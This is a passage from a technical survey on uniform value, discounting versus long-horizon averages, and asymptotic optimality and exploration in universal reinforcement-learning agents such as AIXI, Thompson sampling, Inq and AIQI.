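The corresponding idea for discounting is ε-Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy's normalised discounted value to be within ε of the best for every γ above some threshold below one. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* shows that if a problem has a uniform value v, the best discounted values converge to v as γ approaches one, and an ε-Blackwell optimal policy exists for every ε > 0. This is because a policy whose running averages stay above v − ε also has discounted values of at least about v − ε when γ is close to one, and the best discounted values can't exceed v in the limit.

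The converse is false. Suppose an agent receives 0.51 per step until it switches, which it can do once, at any time, to a sequence of ones and zeros in runs that double in length. The sequence's running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but its discounted value stays within 0.003 of ½ for γ near one. The agent should therefore never switch for any γ close enough to one, so never switching is Blackwell optimal. But an agent that knows its horizon can time its switch so that the horizon falls near the end of a run of ones. Its best average keeps moving between about 0.56 and 0.67 as the horizon grows, so the problem doesn't even have a limit value.

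*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* uses a similar construction with a different sequence and compares it to an earlier one. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, showed that with infinitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not be optimal for average cost. A policy can therefore be optimal for every discount factor near one and still be a poor choice for some long horizons.

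Renault notes that when a uniform value exists, the best value is close to it under any weights that add up to one, never increase over time and put little weight on any one step. This is because such weights are a mixture of m-step averages, mostly with large m. The result covers most ways of discounting by age or delay, but not a criterion that ignores the early steps. For example, in the problem of choosing n, an agent judged only on the second half of m steps would set n = m/2 and score 1.

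### Uniform convergence without a uniform value

In 1987 the game theorist Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence over states guarantees a uniform value. Monderer and Sorin (1993), in *Asymptotic properties in dynamic programming*, showed with a counterexample that it doesn't.

This can happen, for example, when an agent operates a machine that yields a reward of c per step while it runs, where c starts at 1. To run the machine for n steps, the agent must prepare it for n/log₂ n steps without reward. The agent can abandon the preparation at any time but can't stop a run once it starts. At the end of each run, wear lowers c by a fraction 1/√(log₂ n), so longer runs cause less wear.

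If the agent knows it has m steps, it should make one run that lasts until the end. It loses only the preparation time, which is about 1/log₂ m of the steps, and the wear comes too late to matter. For m = 2¹⁰⁰, the loss is about 1%. From any other state, the best m-step average is within about 1/√(log₂ m) of its limit, so convergence is uniform over states but very slow.

An agent that doesn't know its horizon has to keep starting new runs. If it starts with a run of 4 steps and doubles the length each time, preparation takes a shrinking share of its time, but after the run of 2²⁵ steps the machine yields less than a thousandth of its original output. If it squares the length instead, with runs of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 2³² steps, the wear shrinks fast enough for the machine to last for ever. But preparing for the fifth run takes 134 million steps, and by the end of that preparation the running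 average is below 0.001. Any other schedule also either wears out the machine or lets the average keep falling towards zero. The limit value is 1, but no single policy keeps its average above any fixed positive level.

Renault cites a condition from Mertens and Abraham Neyman that rules out such cases. If the discounted values converge uniformly and their total variation is finite, the problem has a uniform value. The total variation is the sum of the changes in the discounted values as γ rises to one, with each change measured at the state where it is largest. In the machine problem, when the effective horizon doubles from 2^i steps, the value of some state changes by an amount of order 1/√i, and these changes add up to infinity.

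Uniform convergence isn't necessary for a uniform value either. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* gives the example of the fixed sequence

1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

Its long-run average is ½ from every starting point, and since the agent has no choices, ½ is also the uniform value. But an agent that starts at the beginning of a block of k ones averages 1 over its first k steps, so convergence isn't uniform over states.

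### Conditions that guarantee a uniform value

The main theorem in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* uses a stricter score than the m-step average. The agent first takes k steps that don't count, and its score is then the lowest of its running averages over the next n steps, as if an adversary could choose when to stop. For each k and n, the best score is a function of the starting state. The theorem assumes that the collection of these functions is precompact, meaning that for any tolerance, there are finitely many functions in the collection such that every other one is within that tolerance of one of them at every state. Under this assumption, a uniform value exists from every state, and the m-step values converge to it uniformly.

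Precompactness implies that for any tolerance there is a number K such that, from every state, the agent can prepare for at most K steps and then keep its running average within that tolerance of the limit value for as long as required. The agent can therefore join such stretches together, each with a smaller tolerance than the last and each long enough that the next preparation hardly affects the average. In the machine problem, no such K exists, because a run of n steps needs n/log₂ n steps of preparation.

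This condition is hard to check directly, so the paper also gives one that refers only to the states, rewards and transitions. The set of states must be precompact under some distance, the reward must be uniformly continuous, and the transitions must be non-expansive. Transitions are non-expansive if, for any two states and any move from the first, some move from the second leaves the resulting states no further apart than the original two. An agent that starts close to another can then stay at least as close forever and collect nearly the same rewards.

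Smooth transitions alone don't guarantee uniform convergence. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses a speed once and moves at that speed from position 0 to position 1, where it stays. The reward is 1 in the middle third and falls continuously to 0 on either side. An agent that knows its horizon can choose a speed that gives an average reward of at least ½, but every speed has a long-run average reward of 0. Small differences in speed grow into large differences in position. After 200 steps, an agent with a speed of 0.001 is at 0.2, where the reward is 0, and one with a speed of 0.002 is at 0.4, where the reward is 1.

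Any MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value, even if its transitions are random and the agent has infinitely many actions. Blackwell's theorem already covered the case of finitely many actions. The new proof treats the probability distribution over states as the state of a deterministic problem whose transitions are non-expansive. A uniform value also exists when the agent can't fully observe the state, provided there are finitely many states and the agent may randomize its actions.

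None of these theorems limits how long the agent may have to wait. *On the limit values in dynamic optimization* (Renault, 2011) gives an MDP with three states. The agent starts in a state with no reward, where it chooses a number α at each step. It moves to a permanent reward of 1 with probability α and to a permanent reward of 0 with probability α^l, where l is a fixed number above one. A smaller α makes the good outcome more likely, so the uniform value is 1. But for l = 1.1, a 90% chance of the good outcome requires α = 9^(−10), and the agent then waits about 3 billion steps on average. With the same l, the best discounted value is about 0.53 at γ = 0.99 and 0.63 at γ = 0.9999.

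In deterministic problems, an agent can achieve the uniform value to within ε using a rule that depends only on the present state. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* proves this by simplifying a good plan into such a rule. If the plan returns to a state and has a good average reward in between, the agent can repeat that loop forever. Otherwise every loop has a poor average, and removing them only improves the plan.

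This rule may have to change with the starting state, and requiring a single continuous rule for all starting states can reduce the reward. In another of the paper's examples, the agent starts somewhere between −1 and 1 and moves once to a point between 2 and 3, where it stays and earns its distance from 2.5 at each step. From any start, the agent can reach 2 or 3 and earn ½ per step. But it can reach only 2 from −1 and only 3 from 1, so a continuous rule must send some starting point in between to 2.5, where the reward is 0.

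### When the limiting policy is average optimal

A designer who solves discounted problems with γ ever closer to one may want to use the policy that the solutions approach. In the waiting problem, that policy waits for ever. *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (Nishimura and Stachurski, 2006) studies a condition from the economist Prajit Dutta that excludes such cases. The condition compares the optimal discounted total from each state, without the factor 1 − γ, with the total from a fixed reference state. The total from any state may exceed the reference total by at most a constant that is the same for all states and all γ. It may fall short by at most an amount that can depend on the state but not on γ. Dutta proved that, for a standard class of problems, if this condition holds and the discounted optimal policies converge in every state as γ approaches one, their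 limit is average optimal.

The condition means that a good or bad start changes the agent's total discounted reward by at most a fixed amount, however patient the agent is. The waiting problem with lasting rewards violates this condition. An agent that already receives almost 1 per step can expect about 200 more in total than an agent at the start when γ = 0.9999, and about 2,000 more when γ = 0.999999.

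Nishimura and Stachurski verify the condition by comparing two copies of the same process. Both copies follow the discounted optimal policy, but they start in different states and face independent random shocks. Let τ be the first time at which the copy that started in the better state is in a state no better than the other copy's. Its advantage is gone by then, so the two starting values differ by at most 2R times the expected value of τ, where R is the largest reward. The condition holds if this expected value has a bound that does not depend on γ and depends on only one of the two starting states.

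For example, suppose that the states are ordered from worst to best, and that higher states lead to higher rewards and higher next states under the optimal policies. Suppose also that, within N steps, the process has a probability of at least ε of rising from the worst state to some middle level or above, and the same minimum probability of falling from the best state to that level or below. In every N steps, the two copies have a chance of at least ε² of changing places, so the expected time until they do is at most N/ε². With N = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 steps, whatever the discount factor.

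Nishimura and Stachurski also apply the method to a standard model of economic growth with random shocks, in which the limit of the optimal saving rules is average optimal. They assume that utility is bounded and point out that the condition cannot hold if utility has no upper bound.

These results start from policies that are optimal for each discount factor. Khlopin (2018), in *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, starts instead from one policy that is nearly optimal for all γ close to one. He shows that it is also nearly optimal for all long horizons if its loss shrinks to zero uniformly over states, the best values also converge uniformly, and the policy doesn't change with time. The reverse also holds. Without uniform convergence the result can fail, as it does for the agent that takes 0.51 forever.

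### Games against an opponent

In a zero-sum stochastic game, the agent faces an opponent who gains whatever the agent loses, and the rewards and the next state depend on both players' actions. The value for m steps is the highest average reward that the agent can guarantee against every opponent. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value when both players observe the state and each other's past actions. Each player then has a single strategy that is nearly optimal over every sufficiently long horizon.

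This is harder to achieve against an opponent than in an MDP, as the Big Match game shows. At each step the opponent picks 0 or 1, and the agent either continues or stops without seeing that choice. If the agent continues, its reward is the opponent's number. If it stops, it receives 1 per step for ever if the opponent picked 0 at that step, and 0 for ever otherwise. The value is ½ for every horizon. An agent that knows it has k steps left should stop with probability 1/(k + 1).

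If the agent doesn't know the horizon, no stopping rule based on time alone guarantees a positive long-run average. The opponent can pick 1 until the agent has almost used up its total chance of ever stopping, and then pick 0 from then on. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that the agent can still guarantee almost ½ if it becomes more likely to stop when the opponent has picked more zeros than ones. The agent therefore needs memory, even though its actions matter in only one state of the game.

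The agreement between long horizons and discounting also extends to games. Khlopin (2018), in *Tauberian theorem for value functions*, derives it from the dynamic programming principle, without further assumptions about the players' strategies. Under this principle, the value of a long game equals the value of playing its first part and then receiving the value of the rest. If either the long-horizon values or the discounted values converge uniformly, then the others also converge uniformly to the same limit.

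Good plans earn reward at a steady rate, but this property doesn't carry over to games. Sorin and colleagues describe a game with a uniform value in which, for every horizon, both players can play optimally from a state with value 0 and still produce a reward of about 1 per step throughout the first half of the horizon.

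## Learning without end under a fixed discount

An agent that has to learn about its environment can't act optimally from the start. With the discount fixed, a natural requirement is that it eventually comes to do so. Whether any policy can meet this depends on how far ahead the agent looks and whether it looks further ahead as it ages.

### Horizons that grow with age

With a constant discount factor, the effective horizon never changes, and the designer has to choose it in advance. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter described the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. In 2006 Hutter studied a more general scheme, in which each step k has its own weight γ_k and the weights have a finite sum. If Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + … is the weight that remains at step k, the agent's value at that step is

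V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / Γ_k.

The effective horizon at age k is the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight, Γ_k, to halve. For the weights 1/(k(k+1)), Γ_k is exactly 1/k, because each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and every term in the sum except the first cancels. The remaining weight falls to 1/(2k) at step 2k, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age.

| Weight of step k | Effective horizon at age k | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
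|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^k (geometric) | constant | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 1.4√k | 5 | 44 | 1,387 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) (quadratic) | k | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| k^(−3/2) (power) | about 3k | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1/(k ln² k) (near-harmonic) | about k² | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10^12 |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the weights in the second row as an example. A fixed lifetime of m steps also fits the scheme, with weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. Its effective horizon is half the remaining lifetime, so it shrinks as the agent ages.

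All these sequences meet the condition for consistent plans, because each weight depends on a step's date rather than its distance from the present. With quadratic weights, step 20 counts for 26% as much as step 10, whether the agent is at step 1 or at step 10. The agent still becomes more farsighted as it ages, because the steps with most of the weight have then passed. The weight of step k + 1 is k/(k + 2) times that of step k, a ratio of 0.33 at k = 1, 0.83 at k = 10 and 0.998 at k = 1,000, so the agent's effective discount factor rises towards one with age.

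A designer can't get the same result by raising γ at every step and letting the agent plan as if the new γ were permanent, because such an agent would keep abandoning its own plans. By contrast, an agent with quadratic weights knows from the start how patient it will be at every later age.

Hutter recommended quadratic weights, partly because they need no time-scale chosen in advance. He compared them to human planning, guessing that people aged k years rarely plan for more than about the next k years. Another reason is that, for any constant γ, an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward when choosing between slot machines with unknown odds can settle on an inferior machine for ever. With quadratic weights, some policies eventually do as well as possible on such machines and in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can always return to every state.

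### Average reward and future discounted value

For a single sequence of rewards, let U be the limit of the average of the first m rewards as m grows. Let V be the limit of V_k, which uses only the rewards from step k onward, as k grows with the weights fixed. Either limit can exist without the other, but Hutter proved that when both exist, they are equal if the rewards are bounded and the weights never increase.

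| Rewards | U | V, geometric weights | V, quadratic weights | V, near-harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ½ | none | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 00, 111, 0000, … | ½ | none | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, … | none | none | none | ½ |

For the alternating rewards under geometric weights, V_k is 1/(1 + γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) just before a 0. With γ = 0.9, it switches between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. V can exist under geometric weights only if the rewards converge. Since V_k = (1 − γ)r_k + γV_(k+1), r_k must converge if V_k does.

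When runs grow by one, the geometric V_k swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become long enough to fill the agent's whole horizon. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so V_k averages over more and more runs. But when runs double, each run is about as long as the agent's age, so the quadratic V_k swings between 1/3 and 2/3. With near-harmonic weights, the horizon is long enough to average out even the doubling runs.

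If kγ_k/Γ_k stays bounded, which roughly means that the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then V exists whenever U does. If Γ_k/(kγ_k) stays bounded, so that the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then U exists whenever V does. Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions. Hutter also showed that neither condition can be relaxed, because for any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some sequence of zeros and ones.

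The proof that U guarantees V rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages. If A_j is the average of the first j rewards, then

V_k = (1/Γ_k) × the sum over j ≥ k of (γ_j − γ_(j+1)) × (jA_j − (k − 1)A_(k−1)).

The last factor is the total of rewards k to j, and the differences γ_j − γ_(j+1) are never negative because the weights never increase. Suppose that every average from step k − 1 onwards is within ε of some number α. Putting the most extreme permitted averages into the formula shows that V_k is within

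(1 + 2(k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k) × ε

of α. With quadratic weights, (k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so the error is below 3ε and vanishes as the averages converge. With geometric weights it is (k − 1)(1 − γ), which grows without limit. On the alternating rewards, the averages come within about 1/(2k) of ½. Multiplying by about 2k(1 − γ) leaves an error bound of about 1 − γ, however large k becomes.

The theorem also requires that the weights never increase. If every odd step has weight 0, the alternating rewards have a V of 0 and a U of ½. Requiring the weights to change smoothly instead is not enough. With the weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², the proportional change from one step to the next tends to 0, but the weights rise and fall in time with the reward runs 1, 00, 111, 0000, … and give a V of about 0.18 instead of ½.

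All of this is consistent with problems where the best m-step averages and the best discounted values have different limits. In Lehrer and Sorin's problem, the agent chooses a number n and then receives n zeros, n ones and zeros forever. U and V are both 0 for every choice of n. The best averages tend to ½ and the best discounted values to ¼ because the agent picks a different n for each horizon or each γ, which produces a different reward sequence each time. Quadratic weights give a third value, about 0.17, which an agent that first faces the choice at a large age k gets from its best choice of n, about 0.71k.

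### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether a single policy can learn to act optimally in every environment that is deterministic and computable, meaning that some computer program generates its responses. They chose this class because it may be close to the largest one of interest if the physical universe is computable. The class includes environments that never return to an earlier state.

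The agent's gap at each step is the best value available from its current history minus the value its policy will get. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the gap does. If the gap were ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all others, its average over the first 1,024 steps would be about 0.005 and would keep falling toward zero, so the policy would be weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps they occupy goes to zero. Both versions ignore losses that the agent can no longer recover.

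| In the class of all deterministic computable environments | Geometric discounting | Weights 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly asymptotically optimal policy | none | none |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal policy that a program can compute | none | none |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal policy that no program can compute | exists | none |

The first row holds for every computable discount sequence, and the second holds for every discount sequence, computable or not. In both rows, policies are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action after the same history.

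The second row has the simplest proof. If a program can compute the agent's policy, then a computable environment can run that program to predict the agent's next action. The environment gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent's value is 0 at every step, while the best possible value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter do not regard this as a serious obstacle in practice, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself and the world is not usually adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents.

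### A reward that only long exploration unlocks

To rule out strong optimality, Lattimore and Hutter start with an environment that has two actions. "Up" always gives reward ½ and "down" always gives reward 0. Suppose γ = 0.99. Taking "down" 29 times in a row lowers the agent's value at the start of those 29 steps from 0.5 to 0.374. A strongly optimal policy can't lose this much value infinitely often, so after some step T it never takes "down" 29 times in a row.

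Now consider another environment that is identical up to step T. After that, the 29th consecutive "down" and every later "down" pay 1. The agent never completes the block, so it sees the same rewards as before and behaves the same way, and its value never rises above ½. Taking "down" from now on would be worth about 0.755, so the gap stays above ¼ forever and the policy fails in this environment. The block has 29 steps because that many steps carry a quarter of the discount weight. For any other computable discount, a program can work out the corresponding number and build a matching environment.

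This argument does not apply to a geometric agent that only has to be weakly optimal. The agent can repeat a run of 29 "down" actions at increasingly long intervals, so that these tests take up a vanishing share of its time.

With quadratic weights, the tests must get longer as the agent ages. In this version of the proof, "up" pays ½ and "down" pays ¼, and after step T the reward of 1 becomes available only if the agent takes "down" from some step t until step 2t. A test that starts at step t therefore takes t steps. During the first half of each test, the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best. By the end of the test, these steps make up a quarter of all the steps so far, so the average gap is then at least 1/64, however rarely the agent runs a test. A weakly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop running such tests. In the environment where a later test would have succeeded,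 its value then stays at ½ or less, while taking "down" from the current step on would be worth at least 5/8.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At each step k, it also starts a burst of log k random actions with probability 1/k. With natural logarithms, the agent on average starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps and spends roughly 100 steps exploring.

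The agent's chosen model can change only finitely often, because the agent only moves down the list and can't pass the true environment. Suppose the final model led to poor decisions for a lasting share of the time. Then infinitely many bursts would start at moments when acting optimally for the true environment over one effective horizon would expose the model's error. In each of these bursts, the random actions have some fixed chance of matching that optimal behaviour exactly. Eventually one burst would match it and the agent would reject the model, so the model could not have been final.

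This guarantee takes effect too slowly to be useful. For γ = 0.99 and an average gap of 0.1, the proof relies on bursts of 368 steps, and the schedule first reaches that length after about 10^160 steps. The policy is also uncomputable, partly because no program can find the first environment on the list that fits the history. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) later gave a weakly optimal agent that a program can compute if it may keep revising its answer before settling on one. The same is true of the ε-optimal version of AIXI.

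### Patience against experience

The weights Hutter recommended in 2006 are therefore the ones that rule out even weak optimality in the 2011 theorem. The two results are compatible because they concern different environments. With slot machines, an agent can learn about a machine from separate short trials, and a longer horizon gives it more reason to run them. In the class of all computable environments, some rewards appear only after an uninterrupted effort as long as the agent's horizon. An agent whose horizon equals its age must spend a fixed fraction of its life on every such attempt.

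Geometric discounting succeeds partly because it sets a lower standard. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a permanent reward that takes 10,000 steps to unlock has a weight of about 2 × 10^(−44), so the agent can miss it forever and still count as optimal. Quadratic weights raise the standard as the agent ages, so a reward at any fixed delay eventually has enough weight to matter.

Whether an exploration schedule works also depends on how the limits in patience and time are combined. The schedule in the 2011 policy doesn't depend on γ, so the same one works for every fixed γ below one as time goes to infinity. Under quadratic weights, patience grows with experience, since the agent's effective discount factor at age k is about 1 − 2/k, and no schedule works. Weights such as e^(−√k)/√k fall between these cases, with a horizon that grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's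 age. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* states that the horizon must grow more slowly than age for weak optimality to be possible.

Dropping the discount doesn't help. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that maximises total undiscounted reward in environments where that total cannot exceed 1. All their negative results still hold, but their positive result does not.

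### Why AIXI stops exploring

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI already weighs what it could learn from an action against the reward it would give up, so it may seem to need no exploration schedule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in any particular environment. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, which refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is. Lattimore and Hutter describe the key step of the proof as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

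The two-action example shows how this can happen. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent gives probability p to the environment where 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1. Testing this by taking 29 "downs" is worth 0.755 if the reward unlocks and 0.374 if it doesn't, while taking "up" forever is worth 0.5. The test is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.33. An agent with p = 0.1 never runs the test, so it never sees evidence that could change p. The threshold falls to about 0.03 when γ = 0.999, but it stays above zero for every γ below 1.

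A broader prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent also considers environments where the test starts to work only at step 1,000, or at step 2,000, and so on without end. Each failed test rules out all the environments where it should already have worked. The prior probabilities have a finite sum, so the total probability of the remaining environments shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below the threshold. The agent then stops testing for good, even if it is in one of those environments.

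According to Leike, Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is self-optimising in any class of environments where some policy is. A policy is self-optimising if its gap from the optimal value closes on every history, including histories that another policy produced. Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising in that class.

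The prior can do more damage than this. As Leike and colleagues summarise it, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any policy that earns some reward, however bad, there is a prior that makes a Bayesian agent follow it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise attributes AIXI's asymptotic failure to the choice of prior, and names added exploration as a remedy.

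### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents add exploration to Bayesian learning, and each achieves a different guarantee.

| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on the discount |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp (2013) | weak asymptotic optimality | horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | expected gap goes to zero | weights have a finite sum |
| Inq (2019) | strong asymptotic optimality | horizon stays bounded |
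| AIQI (2026) | gap eventually stays within about ε | weights shrink at least geometrically |

Tor Lattimore introduced BayesExp, which normally acts like AIXI but has phases in which it chooses the actions it expects to learn most from. Unlike the 2011 policy, it also works in environments that involve chance.

An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the two-action example, an agent with p = 0.1 has a 10% chance of running the test each time it draws, so it will eventually run the test even though it expects to lose more reward than it gains. The agent also has to keep following the policy it chose until the horizon ends, and Leike concludes from this that agents should explore for a whole effective horizon instead of taking isolated random actions.

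Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap of Thompson sampling goes to zero in any countable class of environments, even with quadratic weights. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem. A Thompson sampler with quadratic weights may run infinitely many tests, each lasting as long as the sampler has already run and lowering its average, but the probability that it is running a test at any given step goes to zero. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) and some later papers describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but that is a different property, and Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling has it.

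They also showed that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In their example, reaching a reward might take two consecutive moves in an unpromising direction, and the agent can never rule out that the path will open later. It therefore keeps trying, at longer and longer intervals. After the first move the best choice is to turn back, but the agent has committed to both and makes the second. With γ = 0.9, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is then at least 0.045, and with probability one this happens infinitely often.

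Such exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 stays with the first machine and loses a total of 1 over 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500.

It was not known whether any policy could be strongly optimal until *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proved that an agent called Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The 2011 impossibility result applies to deterministic policies, which must either stop exploring or suffer a definite loss each time they explore. Inq avoids it by acting at random, since a random policy can explore infinitely often with a probability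 that goes to zero.

At every step, Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, each planned to be as informative as possible. It takes the next action of an m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It chooses again at the next step, so it can abandon an expedition partway. Because the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, but only once the agent can predict the results of every course of action.

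This freedom to turn back makes long expeditions very rare. To complete a ten-step expedition by this route, Inq has to choose that same expedition on ten separate occasions, each with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the probability of completing it is at most about 4 × 10^(−31). The proof also requires a bounded horizon, which means that for any share of the discount weight, some fixed number of steps must cover that share at every age. Geometric weights satisfy this, but e^(−√k)/√k and quadratic weights don't.

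### AIQI, a universal agent without a model

All these agents reason about which environment they are in. In February 2026, Kim and Lee introduced an agent that doesn't, called Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). It is model-free, which means it learns how much reward its actions lead to without learning how the environment works.

For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It then takes the action with the highest expected total, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random. The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture of many possible predictors. The agent learns the true H-step total only after H steps have passed, so AIQI keeps N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and uses them in rotation. This way, the totals from a mixture's earlier predictions are available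 by the time it predicts again.

For any ε above zero, AIQI can be set up to be strongly asymptotically optimal to within ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 10,000 reward levels, an H of 917 steps and an N of at least 1,307. The agent may take at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) had observed that simpler forms of exploration were known to work only in much more restricted classes of environments. AIQI's random actions are enough because τ never falls. If the agent has |A| actions, every sequence of L actions has a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^L at every age, so the agent never stops trying any plan of that length. It also never stops making random mistakes, so ε can't be zero. Getting a smaller ε requires a different agent with a smaller τ.

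The proof then works from single actions to whole plans. When its predictions are accurate, the agent can't gain much by changing a single action. If this holds now and at every point along an optimal plan for the next L steps, then the whole plan can't gain much either, apart from a remainder of at most γ^L. In the example above, L is 391. With two actions, random exploration alone would produce a particular sequence of that length with probability about 10^(−1682). The predictions must be accurate enough to allow for such rare sequences, and the theorem doesn't estimate how long it takes to reach that accuracy.

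AIQI also needs a "grain of truth", meaning that its predictors must include the correct one for its own behaviour. This requirement is circular because that behaviour depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, the idealised device that also appears in the procrastination paradox. The same proof method gives an ε-guarantee for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that models both its environment and itself, provided that it also takes occasional random actions.

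AIQI is weaker than AIXI in that it may fail to learn from another agent's experience. Suppose that an episode's reward is 1 if every action is "1", 0 if the first action is "1" but a later one isn't, and 0.3 if the first action is anything else. AIQI watches an agent that starts with "1" but completes the sequence only 15% of the time. It estimates that starting with "1" is worth 0.15, which is less than 0.3, so it chooses a different first action even though it could complete the sequence itself.

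Kim and Lee tested a computable version on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a 4×4 grid. Given the same computing time, it earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI, which has to plan ahead by simulation. These tests provide little evidence about the theorem, because they used horizons of only 2 to 12 steps and at most 13 reward levels, and they set N equal to H, which omits the extra margin the proof needs.

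Beyond geometric discounting, the guarantee extends only to weights that shrink at least as fast, meaning that each weight is eventually less than some fixed fraction λ < 1 of the one before. Under quadratic weights, the ratio of each weight to the one before rises to one. The agent would then have to try longer plans as it ages, and taking random actions at a constant rate would no longer give it a fixed chance of carrying them out.

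## Learning guarantees as the discount factor goes to one

Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount factor γ fixed and lets time go to infinity, so losses that the agent can no longer recover are not counted. Alternatively, one can judge the agent from its first step and let γ go to one. Every loss then counts, but the reward lost during a short period of exploration becomes negligible, because any fixed number of steps carries a vanishing share of the discount weight.

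Learning is measured by regret, which is the best normalised discounted value achievable in the true environment minus the value the agent gets, both counted from the start. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ goes to one. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this definition and calls the family a metapolicy.

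### One policy for each discount factor

The definition lets a designer choose γ first and then build an agent to suit it. The agent might explore for 100 steps if γ = 0.9999 and for 1,000 steps if γ = 0.999999. An anytime algorithm, by contrast, has no information about how long its performance will matter, so it must use the same policy for every γ.

This freedom makes any class that contains only one environment learnable, since the family can use the best policy for each γ. A single policy for every γ may not be enough, even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. In Lehrer and Sorin's problem of choosing n (n zeros, then n ones, then zeros forever), the best n rises with γ. Choosing n = 69 gives a value of ¼ at γ = 0.99 but only 0.007 at γ = 0.9999.

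Kosoy contrasts learnability with sublinear regret, the requirement that Leike uses. Regret here is the best expected undiscounted total reward over m steps minus the agent's expected total, and it must grow more slowly than m under a single policy that doesn't depend on m. Lehrer and Sorin's problem is learnable, but no policy has sublinear regret in it. The best total is m/2, while any fixed policy has a long-run average reward of 0, so its regret grows like m/2.

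The implication holds in the other direction. If one policy's regret per step goes to zero in every environment of a class, its discounted regret also goes to zero as γ goes to one. This is because a discounted value is a weighted mean of running averages, with most of the weight on long averages when γ is near one. The family that uses this policy at every γ therefore learns the class.

### An arm worth trying

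Suppose an agent can choose between two arms at each step. The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm pays either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and the agent gives probability 0.1 to the first possibility. Trying the unknown arm once reveals which it is. If it pays 1 at the first step, the agent keeps choosing it and gets a normalised value of 1. If it pays 0, the agent switches to the known arm and gets 0.5 from then on, for a normalised value of γ/2. The expected value of trying the unknown arm first is therefore 0.1 + 0.45γ, which exceeds the known arm's 0.5 only if γ is above 8/9.

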